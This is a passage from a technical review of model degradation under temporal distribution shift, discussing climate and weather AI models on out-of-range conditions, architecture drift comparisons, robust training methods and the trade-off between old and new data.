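How well a model transferred therefore depended on whether the training data covered the new conditions, not on how different the two climates were on average. Training on both climates fixed the problem in both studies without using more data. Rasp and colleagues used half a year of data from each climate, and the network also worked at the temperatures in between. This fix requires a simulation of the future, which lenders and hospitals do not have.

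### Rescaling the inputs

Another remedy is to express the inputs in a form that keeps new values inside the old range. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) replaced three inputs whose values shift as the climate warms. The most important was humidity. Warm air can hold much more water vapour, so the amount of vapour goes far beyond its old range in a warmer climate. They replaced it with relative humidity, which is that amount divided by the maximum the air can hold, and which stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate.

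They also replaced temperature with a measure of how buoyant a rising parcel of air would be, and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface. They fixed these formulas in advance from physics instead of learning them, and ranked the candidates on a smaller warming than the one in the main test.

The table shows the mean squared errors of models trained on a cold, water-covered planet. The warm climate is 8°C warmer than the training climate, and the last column shows errors on a cold planet with continents.

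| Model | Cold climate | Warm climate | Cold climate with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear regression, rescaled inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |

The two networks have nearly equal error in the cold climate, but in the warm climate the first has five times the error of the second. Ranking models by in-period accuracy even gives the wrong order here, because linear regression with the original inputs is clearly worse than the network with the same inputs in the cold climate but far better in the warm one. That network's error in the warm climate also grew the longer it trained on the cold climate.

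Some of the increase in error occurs because the warm climate is harder to predict. A reference network trained on the warm climate had an error of 362 on it, about twice the error of the cold-climate networks on the cold climate. When the cold-climate networks were tested on the warm climate, their error was six times the reference network's with the original inputs and 17% larger with rescaled inputs.

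Beucler and colleagues examined which inputs two networks relied on, both trained on the warm climate, one with the original inputs and one with rescaled inputs. With the original inputs, the predicted heating at one height depended on temperature and humidity at nearly all heights. Some of that is physically plausible, since air rises from the surface. But moisture high up also seemed to influence the air below it, and they suspected that the network had learned non-causal correlations between heights. With rescaled inputs, each prediction depended mainly on conditions near its own height.

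They also point to two earlier networks, one for ocean currents and one for classifying thunderstorms, that worked well in a warmer climate without this treatment. This may be because both relied heavily on the speed of the water or air, and the distribution of speeds barely changed with warming.

Rescaling solved the problem it was designed for but was less reliable for others. When Beucler and colleagues moved networks from a warm water planet to a warm planet with continents, rescaling lowered the error only from 1,354 to 1,241. When they moved networks from a cold planet with continents to a cold water planet, rescaling raised the error from 247 to 312. They also tested the networks only on stored simulation data, not inside a running climate model, where a network affects its own later inputs and small errors can push it into conditions absent from its training data.

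### Equal on the past, different on the future

Whole climate models built with AI show the same difference between past and future. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them from six groups. All were trained on data for 1979 to 2014 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations and a physical model. Given the actual sea temperatures, the AI models simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional physical model, and most had smaller average errors.

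The organisers then asked for simulations with the sea 2°C and 4°C warmer everywhere. Physical models predict that the land would warm more than the sea. Two AI systems, NeuralGCM and DLESyM, matched this pattern fairly closely. Two versions of ArchesWeather predicted warming, but without the extra warming over land. ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 predicted that the land would cool. Nobody can observe such a planet, but cooling land would contradict well-understood physics.

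ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 also captured the recent warming least accurately in a milder test on 2015–2024, the ten years after the training data ended. A forward test on real data can therefore reveal a weakness that becomes severe under a larger shift. This test didn't reveal every weakness, though, because the ArchesWeather models followed the recent warming well but still missed the extra warming over land.

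The organisers of the comparison also banned carbon dioxide concentration as an input. It rose steadily throughout the training years, so a network can use it as a clock and memorise when particular events happened, such as a major El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific). The ban probably removed useful information too. An earlier version of ACE2 that used carbon dioxide had captured the warming trend, and Henn and colleagues think removing this input explains why ACE2.1 did not.

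*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that simulating the historical climate well is necessary but not enough to make a climate model credible.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A narrower version of the question in weather forecasting is whether a network trained on weather with only moderate storms can forecast an extreme one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by removing the strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps.

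Sun and colleagues deleted every training example from 1979–2015 in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data. A control dataset left out the same amount of data but kept the strong cyclones. A third dataset left out strong cyclones only from the western Pacific, and a fourth left them out only from the North Atlantic. The researchers trained a model five times, from different starting weights, on each of these four datasets and on the original.

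The test used 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The full and control versions forecast them fairly well but tended to make them too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones produced forecasts that barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

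Ordinary scores didn't reveal this, because all three versions were about equally accurate for global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones. Checking the range of the inputs might not have helped either. Storms outside the tropics often reach pressures below 988 hPa, so such pressures were common in the training data. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts rather than from the heat released by condensing water, and the network couldn't apply what it had learned from them to tropical cyclones.

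The model could partly apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. The version trained without strong Pacific cyclones still forecast that Pacific storms would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, and it did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 storms there. So for this model, success depended on whether the training data contained a similar storm somewhere in the world.

Sun and colleagues expect the failure to apply to other AI weather models, but they tested only one, and it predicts a single outcome instead of a range. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for StormGen, a different kind of model that generates possible rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen generated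 many storms in the withheld range when given only the first rainfall of each withheld storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one.

This is an easier task than the one Sun and colleagues set, because the instruction given to StormGen already indicated that the storm would be extreme. A generator that can produce a Harvey-like storm may still be unable to predict which storm will become Harvey-like.

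### Are record-breaking days outside the training data?

Weather records provide a larger test, since some place on Earth breaks one nearly every day. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected 162,751 heat records from 2020, along with tens of thousands of cold and wind records. They counted a heat record when the temperature at a place on land exceeded everything measured there in the same calendar month of 1979–2017. Three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) had larger errors on these cases than HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European weather centre. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

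Two replies appeared in October 2026. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that the comparison was unfair. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES calculates a single possible outcome, which may well be extreme.

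Suppose the best possible forecast for a day is 38°C, give or take two degrees, and the local record is 40°C. Among such days that break the record, a forecast of 38°C is always more than two degrees too low, and the error grows with the margin by which the record is broken. A perfect forecast of the average would therefore show the same pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. They knew the risk of selecting cases by outcome, and they also compared cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record. HRES still did better, but that check doesn't remove the difference between forecasting an average and forecasting a single possible outcome.

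Wessel and colleagues instead used heat records from 2022 to compare AI systems that produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For the AI system WeatherNext 2, the share was only 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to 9% to 16%, removing much of its disadvantage on this measure. The AI systems still did better after the correction on scores that also penalise false alarms.

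Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, extended the test to four AI ensembles and to records broken by larger margins. They counted only values more extreme than any from 1979 to 2021, and none of the models had trained on later data. The AI systems beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold at almost every margin. Their lead on heat grew with the margin, partly because the physical ensemble predicted too many extreme records. Their lead on wind shrank as the margins and forecast times grew.

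Even the models that Zhang and colleagues tested look better under a different score. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every forecast the same way and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that all the models it compared contained similar information, and that their rankings depended largely on how each score treats poor calibration. The growing error on record-breaking events is therefore weak evidence that the models failed to extrapolate.

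These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a local record can be ordinary weather elsewhere. In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the highest amount in the training data for its region, and two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead. The explanation reported in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) is that the models had learned from similar events in other regions. Sun and colleagues had removed strong cyclones from the training data for every region, which left no similar examples to learn from. No 2026 study has repeated their experiment with the newer ensemble systems.

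Those systems underestimate strong cyclones even though their training data includes such storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. On the 2025 storms, the best system, FGN, forecast storm location better than the physical ensemble in about 90% of cases. But FGN and another system, GenCast, tended to underestimate peak winds.

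The training data are a likely cause. ERA5 understates cyclone winds, and both systems were trained on it before being fine-tuned on analyses with stronger winds. After fine-tuning, the distribution of their predicted storm intensities was still close to ERA5's.

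## Which architectures and training methods last longest?

A team can choose its network and training method, but it can't control how its data will change. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti compared 21 image networks and about 20 text networks to see which lose the least accuracy over time.

Their image task was to predict a student's sex from yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, divided into 104 yearly periods. In one text task, the networks predicted star ratings from 300,000 Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. In the other, they assigned arXiv papers from 2000–2025 to seven subject categories, using titles and abstracts. For each period, Holzinger and Colletti trained every network on all the data up to that point and tested it on every period. They repeated the training with five random seeds for the portraits and three for the texts.

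The image networks come from four families that differ in how much spatial structure their designers built in. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats the pixels as one long list. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters over the image, so it can recognise a pattern anywhere in it. A ResNet is a CNN with shortcuts between layers, which make deep networks easier to train. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and learns how to relate them. Each family has small, medium and large versions (S, M and L), with between 75,000 and 2.2 million weights. Holzinger and Colletti also tested nine frozen encoders.

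The table shows some of the portrait results. In-period accuracy is the average of the drift matrix's diagonal, and forward accuracy is the average over all later periods. The last column corrects for guessing, which gets half the portraits right.

| Model | In-period accuracy | Forward accuracy | Points lost | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 68% |
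| CNN-M | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 | 67% |
| ResNet-L | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 65% |
| MLP-L | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 65% |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 69% |
| CLIP-B32 (frozen) | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 | 61% |
| MLP-S | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 63% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that perform best within a period degrade fastest over time. CNNs and ResNets lost 12 to 14 points, frozen encoders lost 7.9 to 10.4, and the small MLP lost only 7.1. They attribute this to CNNs picking up local details that separate the classes very well within a period but are the first to change. Maps of which pixels most affected the predictions are consistent with this explanation. A CNN trained on portraits up to 1970 relied mainly on two compact spots at the eyes, while an MLP used the whole frame, including the background.

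### Do sharper models really age faster?

The last column of the table doesn't support that conclusion. The medium CNN kept 67% of its advantage over guessing, and the small MLP kept 63%. Eight of the nine frozen encoders kept between 50% and 61%, less than any of the CNNs, ResNets or MLPs. A model that is barely better than guessing can lose only a few points of that advantage. The large CNN was also the most accurate model on later portraits, 17 points ahead of the small MLP.

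The ranking also depends on the training year. Among models trained on portraits up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the CNNs 16.7. Among models trained up to 1978, every family did better on later portraits than on those from 1978, so the 1978 portraits must have been unusually hard. The models trained only on 1905 scored between 40% and 70% in-period, always a multiple of ten, which suggests a tiny test set. Their forward accuracy was close to 50%. These models had little accuracy to lose over time, but the averages still include them.

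Differences in model size also complicate the comparison between architectures. The medium and large MLPs lost more than 12 points, about as much as the small CNN, so the small MLP's lower loss probably has more to do with its size than with its lack of spatial structure. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the families for size, and that the smallest MLP, CNN and ResNet lost less than their larger versions.

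The Amazon reviews support their conclusion better. Here the score is an error, computed separately for each star rating and then averaged so that the many five-star reviews don't dominate. Recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, had some of the lowest errors on the training period, but their errors grew the most, by 0.106 to 0.128. A simple network that averages the words and ignores their order started with a higher error, but that error grew by only 0.075 to 0.089.

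The pattern remains when each model is compared with a baseline that predicts three stars for every review and has an error of 2.0. The recurrent network that deteriorated most over time kept 90% of its advantage over this baseline, compared with 94% for the medium-sized word-averaging network and 96% for the frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3. But the recurrent network still had the lowest error of the three on later reviews (0.824, against 0.834 and 0.849).

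The word-averaging networks had a lower forward error than the recurrent ones (0.99 versus 1.10) when both were trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014. The recurrent networks were ahead again when the training data extended to early 2017. The 2014 models had the least training data, so they may have overfitted.

On the arXiv papers, the networks trained for the task all had an in-period AUROC between 97% and 98% and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points. The frozen encoders ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 lost the most, 7.3 and 6.5 points, and were also the least accurate in-period. DeBERTa-v3 had been the steadiest model on the Amazon reviews, so its durability did not carry over from that task to this one.

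Both text comparisons probably understate ageing, because every text network used an encoder (usually RoBERTa from 2019) whose pretraining data may overlap with the test years. The same applies to the frozen image encoders.

The models that were more accurate in-period degraded faster on one of the three datasets. On all three, the model with the best in-period score came first or second on later data, so in-period accuracy was a better guide than the conclusion implies. I would not choose a less accurate architecture in the hope that it will last longer unless a time-ordered test on the team's own data shows that it does.

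### Changing the training method

A team can change the training objective instead of the network. Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with 12 alternatives on the Wild-Time tasks.

Several of these look for patterns that hold in every period. They need the data in groups, so Yao and colleagues slid a window along the timeline and treated each position as a group. Ten years of data with a three-year window give eight overlapping groups. One method, CORAL, adds a penalty when the network's internal features have different statistics in different groups:

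$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g, g'} \lVert C_g(\theta) - C_{g'}(\theta) \rVert^2$$

θ is the network's weights, L is the average loss, $C_g$ records how the features vary together in group g, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that features that looked alike in all past windows will also look alike in the next one. Aligning the features can backfire when the real class frequencies change, because it then removes a genuine difference.

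Worst-group training (GroupDRO) minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

This protects against a return of the hardest past period, but not against a new kind of period. It can also focus training on a group that is hard only because its labels are noisy.

Continual learning updates one model period by period. Plain fine-tuning pulls the model towards recent patterns but can erase older ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits the forgetting by making it costly to change weights that mattered in earlier periods:

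$$\min_\theta \; L_t(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

$F_i$ estimates how important weight i was for the old data.

Weight averaging (SWA) averages the network's weights from several points during training, which tends to make the final network depend less on randomness in the last few training steps. Other methods in the comparison blend pairs of training examples (mixup and LISA) or first learn image features without labels.

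The table gives forward scores for ordinary training and five of the alternatives. As before, mortality scores are AUROCs multiplied by 100, and the rest are accuracies.

| Method | Yearbook | Satellite images | Readmission | Mortality | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| CORAL | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
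| GroupDRO | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| Weight averaging | 84.3 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 44.4 |

No method beat ordinary training consistently. On five of the six tasks, at least one of the 12 alternatives scored higher than ordinary training, but with that many alternatives this would often happen by luck. The scores for ordinary training had a standard deviation across seeds of 6 points on the yearbook task and 9 points on mortality, so even a 5-point lead on those two tasks is weak evidence that a method is better.

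The 4.4-point gain from fine-tuning on arXiv is more convincing, because ordinary training varied by only about 1 point between seeds and all four continual learning methods made a similar gain. Yao and colleagues attribute this to gradual change, which favours a model biased towards the latest data. The same methods lost about 10 points on the satellite images.

Yao and colleagues chose each method's settings using held-out data from the training years, which favours settings that work well in those years. If a method uses a penalty to give up some of that accuracy for better accuracy in later years, they may therefore have set the penalty too low.

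### Predicting the weights of a future model

The alternatives above are meant to produce one model that suits every period. A more ambitious approach is to track how the weights change between periods and extend the trend. Suppose a lender's model gives a missed bill a weight of 1.0 in 2021 and 1.2 in 2022. Extending the trend would give a weight of 1.4 for 2023, before the lender has any data from that year.

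Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea on news text and on four of the Wild-Time tasks. They trained a model on each period in turn, starting from the previous period's weights. They then estimated a future model from the saved weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_t$ in three ways:

$$\text{averaging: } \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i \qquad \text{shrinking: } \alpha\,\theta_t \qquad \text{extrapolation: } \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}$$

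They set α to the value that would have worked best one step earlier, so the choice used no future data. None of the three methods consistently beat the unmodified latest model. Averaging brought back outdated patterns. Shrinking the weights made the model less confident and helped slightly on the news text, but not on the Wild-Time tasks. Extrapolation did worse than the latest model throughout.

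To check whether a badly chosen α had caused the poor results, Madaan and colleagues also tuned it for the news summaries on future data, which would not be available in practice. The best value changed erratically from month to month and was sometimes negative, meaning that a step backwards along the trend would have worked better than a step forwards.

This is difficult partly because a network can compute the same function with different weights. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the function. The difference in weights between two separately trained models can therefore be mostly noise. Starting each model from the previous one's weights keeps them comparable and improved every method in the study, but it did not make the trend predictable.

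In the same month, Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, reported a method that did beat ordinary training. It forecasts which past periods the future will resemble, a much smaller problem than forecasting millions of weights:

1. Train a base model on all past data in the ordinary way.
2. Fine-tune it on one period at a time, from the newest to the oldest, while keeping the weights close together. This gives one "expert" per period.
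3. Reduce the differences between the experts and the base model to a few main directions, and plot each expert as a point.
4. Forecast where the next point will fall, using a standard time-series model.
5. Average the experts' weights, giving more weight to experts near the forecast.

Across seven benchmarks, including four from Wild-Time, average forward accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.8%, with a gain on every one. Training cost about a third more. Liu and colleagues also tested simpler versions, which show where the gain comes from:

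| Version | Average forward accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all periods | 72.7% |
| The newest period's expert alone | 74.1% |
| Equal average of all experts | 74.6% |
| Average weighted by the forecast | 75.8% |

Nearly half the gain comes from finishing the training on the newest data. Most of that comes from the yearbook photos, where the newest expert gained 7 points. On the other six benchmarks, it gained an average of only 0.5 points.

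Forecasting seems to matter less on some tasks than the method's name suggests. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the past periods to remove any trend, the method still scored 95.5% on the yearbook photos, compared with 96.0% in the correct order and 88.5% for ordinary training. On the satellite images, shuffling removed more than half of the gain. On the HuffPost headlines, the method had only four past periods to forecast from, and the total gain was 0.6 points.

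I don't think this contradicts the findings of Madaan and colleagues, who assumed a team keeps only its old models and who averaged models that had each drifted towards a different period. Liu and colleagues kept the old data and built every expert from one base model. When they used only a 10% sample of the old data, their method's lead over ordinary step-by-step training shrank to a little over one point. They also assume change is smooth, and say they cannot guarantee good performance after an abrupt shift.

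In the same study, older methods that model change over time did well on small datasets but badly on large ones. One of them, GI, reached 96.4% on the yearbook photos, slightly more than the new method, but only 50.8% on the satellite images, where ordinary training reached 59.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to GI, because Liu and colleagues could not run all of it on the large datasets.

Extrapolation can work when the trend is regular. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) introduces LoTiC, which extrapolates a small set of add-on weights and leaves the rest of the network alone. In one test, each period's data are the previous period's data rotated by 18 degrees. Networks of up to 8 billion weights, trained with LoTiC on 15 such periods, were over 97% accurate on the next five. On rotated images of handwritten digits, LoTiC's error was about half that of the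 best competing method. But a constant rotation is easy to extrapolate, and few real datasets change so regularly.

### Giving the model the date

A single network can also change its predictions over time if the date is one of its inputs. If the timestamp is added as a number, every future date is larger than any in the training data. Cai and Ye found that adding it this way lowered scores on the industrial datasets of the TabReD benchmark by 0.05% on average. Splitting the date into year, month, day, hour, minute and second lowered them by 0.39%.

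Their alternative turns the timestamp t into waves that repeat over a year, a month, a week and a day. For each cycle of length T, the network receives:

$$\left[\sin\frac{2\pi k t}{T},\; \cos\frac{2\pi k t}{T}\right], \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots, K$$

With T set to a week, every Monday at noon produces the same values, so the inputs for a future date stay within the range the network was trained on. Larger values of k add faster waves, which let the network represent more complicated patterns within the week. A small trainable layer then combines the waves. An optional extra input, the rescaled date, can capture a steady trend, but its values for future dates fall outside the training range.

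Cai and Ye designed these inputs after noticing that networks lost information about time. In an insurance dataset with clear weekly and yearly cycles, a plain network's internal features distinguished little more than weekdays from weekends. With the new inputs, the features differed clearly by day of the week.

The improvement in scores was small, averaging 0.54% across three types of network. Most of that came from the plain network, which gained 1.31%. ModernNCA gained 0.30%, and a network that already used a special encoding for its numerical inputs gained 0.01%. In the same study, changing how the data was divided into training and validation sets improved scores about four times as much.

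The approach also depends on training data that covers each cycle more than once. If a lender has only ten months of data, the yearly wave never repeats, so the network can use it to identify the date of each example, as with carbon dioxide in the climate models.

### Preparing for the worst plausible future

A team that can't forecast the future can prepare for a range of possible futures. Xiong and colleagues do this with ADAPT, a three-step method they tested on the Boston suicide-risk models whose decay was described earlier.

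First, ADAPT fits a separate model to each past year and to the current year. Each is a logistic regression, so it is just a list of coefficients. Next, it forms weighted mixtures of these lists and keeps the mixtures that still predict well enough on held-out current patients. This set C of mixtures stands for the plausible futures. Finally, it picks the coefficients β whose loss is lowest in the worst of them:

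$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \; \max_{\gamma \in C} \; L(\beta; \gamma)$$

L(β; γ) is the loss of β if the true relation between the inputs and the outcome is γ. Plain worst-case methods such as Maximin lack ADAPT's check on current patients, so they also guard against mixtures that are clearly obsolete. An approximation lets ADAPT solve the problem in one step. ADAPT needs only the old models' coefficients, so a hospital doesn't have to keep or share old patient records.

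The data came from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and covered patients with a mental health diagnosis from 2005 onwards. The models predicted suicide attempts within a year of a randomly chosen visit, using 103 features such as diagnoses and medications, plus age, gender and race. Xiong and colleagues also tested the Boston models on patients from Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina.

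The table compares ADAPT with Maximin and with the model trained on all earlier years together. Decay is again the share of above-chance AUROC lost relative to a new model trained with the same method.

| Method | AUROC on same-year patients | Decay after 2 years | Decay after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.57% | 7.65% |
| All years together | 0.800 | 5.14% | 12.1% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.47% | 5.16% |

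ADAPT's performance fell by an average of about 1.3% a year over two years and 1.0% a year over eight, compared with 2.6% and 1.5% for the model trained on all years together. Models trained only on the current year lost more than 17% after eight years.

Maximin is another example of why decay is a poor measure on its own, even after a correction for chance. It had the lowest eight-year decay, but its AUROC was only 0.73 at the start. ADAPT's would still be about 0.79 after eight years, estimated by applying its decay to its average score.

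ADAPT kept its advantage on patients from 2020. With training data that ended in 2015, it scored 0.863, against 0.824 for the model trained on all years together. On Duke's patients from 2020, ADAPT averaged 0.800 over the different training years, and the next best method averaged 0.771. ADAPT's performance at Duke decayed by 2.64% after two years, almost the same as in Boston.

These results are encouraging, but they cover one outcome, and the models are not neural networks. Xiong and colleagues suggest applying ADAPT to the last layers of a pretrained network but have not tested this. The method also assumes that the future will be a mixture of the past. If a coefficient has ranged between 0.8 and 1.4, no mixture can reach 1.6, so ADAPT doesn't prepare for a trend that continues past its old limits. In Xiong and colleagues' simulations, later coefficients were largely mixtures of earlier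 ones, which suits ADAPT. They say that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

### Using new text without new labels

The methods so far are for teams that have no data from the new period. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2026) presents KARITA, a method for teams that already have new inputs but no labels for them. KARITA selects new documents that look unfamiliar because the old model is unsure about them, their features are unusual, or they contain rare technical terms. For each one, it finds the three most similar labeled documents from the old period. It then replaces terms in those old documents with synonyms that match the newer vocabulary, and trains the old model further on the result.

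The scores below are F1 times 100, pooled over all labels:

| Model | Hospital notes | EU laws | Computer science abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | 52.9 | 64.5 | 45.9 |
| Best of four other adaptation methods | 55.2 | 64.8 | 50.6 |
| KARITA | 64.0 | 73.7 | 61.6 |
| Model trained on the new period | 76.7 | 86.1 | 72.2 |

KARITA closed 43% to 60% of the gap between the unchanged model and one trained on the new period. The other methods helped little, and some made the model worse. EATA, which adjusts a model using its own predictions on new inputs, scored 7 points below the unchanged model on the hospital notes and 8 points below it on the abstracts.

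For the laws and abstracts, some of the synonyms came from GPT-4o-mini, a language model newer than most of the documents, which a team working in 2015 would not have had. But synonyms from a medical thesaurus alone gave an 11-point gain on the hospital notes, so the method doesn't depend on a language model.

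## Is the old model as good as one retrained on the new period?

Once a team has some labelled cases from the new period, it can use them to update the old model or train a new one. Whether either is worth doing depends mainly on how many new labels there are and how far the data have shifted.

### Five options and a fair comparison

Suppose a lender has a network trained on 10,000 old loans, and now knows the outcomes of 500 new ones. It can:

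- keep the old model unchanged
- freeze the inner layers and fit only a new output layer to the new loans
- fine-tune all the weights on the new loans, starting from the old values
- train a new network from random weights on the new loans alone
- train a new network from random weights on the old and new loans together

To compare these options fairly, the lender has to test them all on the same held-out new loans. Every option that uses new labels should get the same labels, including those set aside for validation.

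Each option should also be given the same tuning effort. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) trained networks on 70 classes of images, added 30 more classes, and compared continuing from the old weights with starting again from random ones. A penalty that keeps weights near their initial random values raised accuracy from 65.3% to 68.6% for the continued network, and from 65.9% to 67.9% for the one trained from scratch. With the penalty on both, the continued network led by 0.7 points, but it would have appeared to lead by 2.7 if it alone had received the penalty.

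The amount of computation is harder to equalise, because the old model has already been trained. Verwimp and colleagues count only the further training, since the earlier computation is already done. That suits a team deciding what to do next, but the continued network has then trained for more steps in total, which may explain some of its accuracy. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (2026) reports each training method's score after the first 100 training steps and again after complete training, which distinguishes a head start from a better final model.

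### How many new samples are old data worth?

The trade-off is easiest to see in a model that estimates a single average. Suppose individual values have standard deviation σ, and the average has moved by Δ since the old period. The mean of m old samples has two sources of error, the offset Δ and random noise with variance σ²/m. The mean of n new samples has only the noise. The expected squared errors are:

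$$\text{old data: } \Delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{new data: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With σ = 1, Δ = 0.1 and m = 10,000, the error from old data is 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101. The error from new data falls to that level when n is about 99, so the old data give a lower error when n is smaller than that.

More old data would hardly change this, because it reduces the noise but not the offset. Even an unlimited supply of old samples is only as useful as σ²/Δ² new ones, which is 100 here. If the average had moved half as far, the limit would be 400.

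The lender can also combine the two. If the old mean gets weight w and the new mean gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is:

$$w^2\left(\Delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right) + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The table gives the errors in ten-thousandths. "Pooled" means that every sample counts equally, whatever its age.

| New samples | Old data only | New data only | Pooled | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
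| 25 | 101 | 400 | 100 | 81 |
| 99 | 101 | 101 | 99 | 51 |
| 400 | 101 | 25 | 93 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 10 | 84 | 9 |

Pooling is barely better than using the old data alone, because the 10,000 old samples far outnumber the new ones. With 1,000 new samples, using only the new data gives almost 90% less error than pooling. The best weighting always gives the lowest error, but calculating it requires knowing Δ.

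The options rank differently from row to row, so their ranking at one number of new labels is weak evidence of their ranking at another. Researchers should therefore plot each option's score against the number of new labels.

Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) designed such a comparison for a network that detects fake videos in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*. They fine-tuned the last layers of an old detector on growing shares of a newer dataset. The dataset shows only about 200 people, each in dozens of videos. The researchers therefore sampled by person rather than by video, because doubling the number of videos of the same people would have added much less information than doubling the number of people.

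The old version of the full detector caught 64% of the newer fakes, while a version trained on the newer dataset caught 99%. The old version's overall accuracy was 69.5%. The reported precision and recall imply that about five in six test videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have been more accurate, at about 83%.

### Choosing a training window

Past data are not all equally old, so a team also has to decide how far back to go. Suppose the true average moves by δ with each new sample. The mean of the last r samples then lags behind the current value by δ(r − 1)/2, and its expected squared error is:

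$$\frac{\delta^2 (r-1)^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{r}, \qquad \text{which is lowest near } r = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the best window is about 27 samples. If the average drifts ten times more slowly, the best window grows to about 126, less than five times as long.

In practice, δ is unknown and may change. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that doesn't require estimating it. The method compares the averages of neighbouring blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more observations, sets to zero any difference small enough to be noise, and shrinks the others. It then reconstructs the latest value from what remains. This amounts to averaging over many observations after a long stable stretch, but relies mostly on the newest ones after a recent jump.

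Baby and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error is at most a certain factor times the error of the best window, counting both its offset and its noise. The factor grows slowly with the number of observations, but it is large, at roughly 140 for 1,000 observations and 95% confidence. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the error scales, but it doesn't guarantee that the error will be small. They also extended the method to two-class classification, where it needs only one training run instead of the several that an earlier adaptive method needed.

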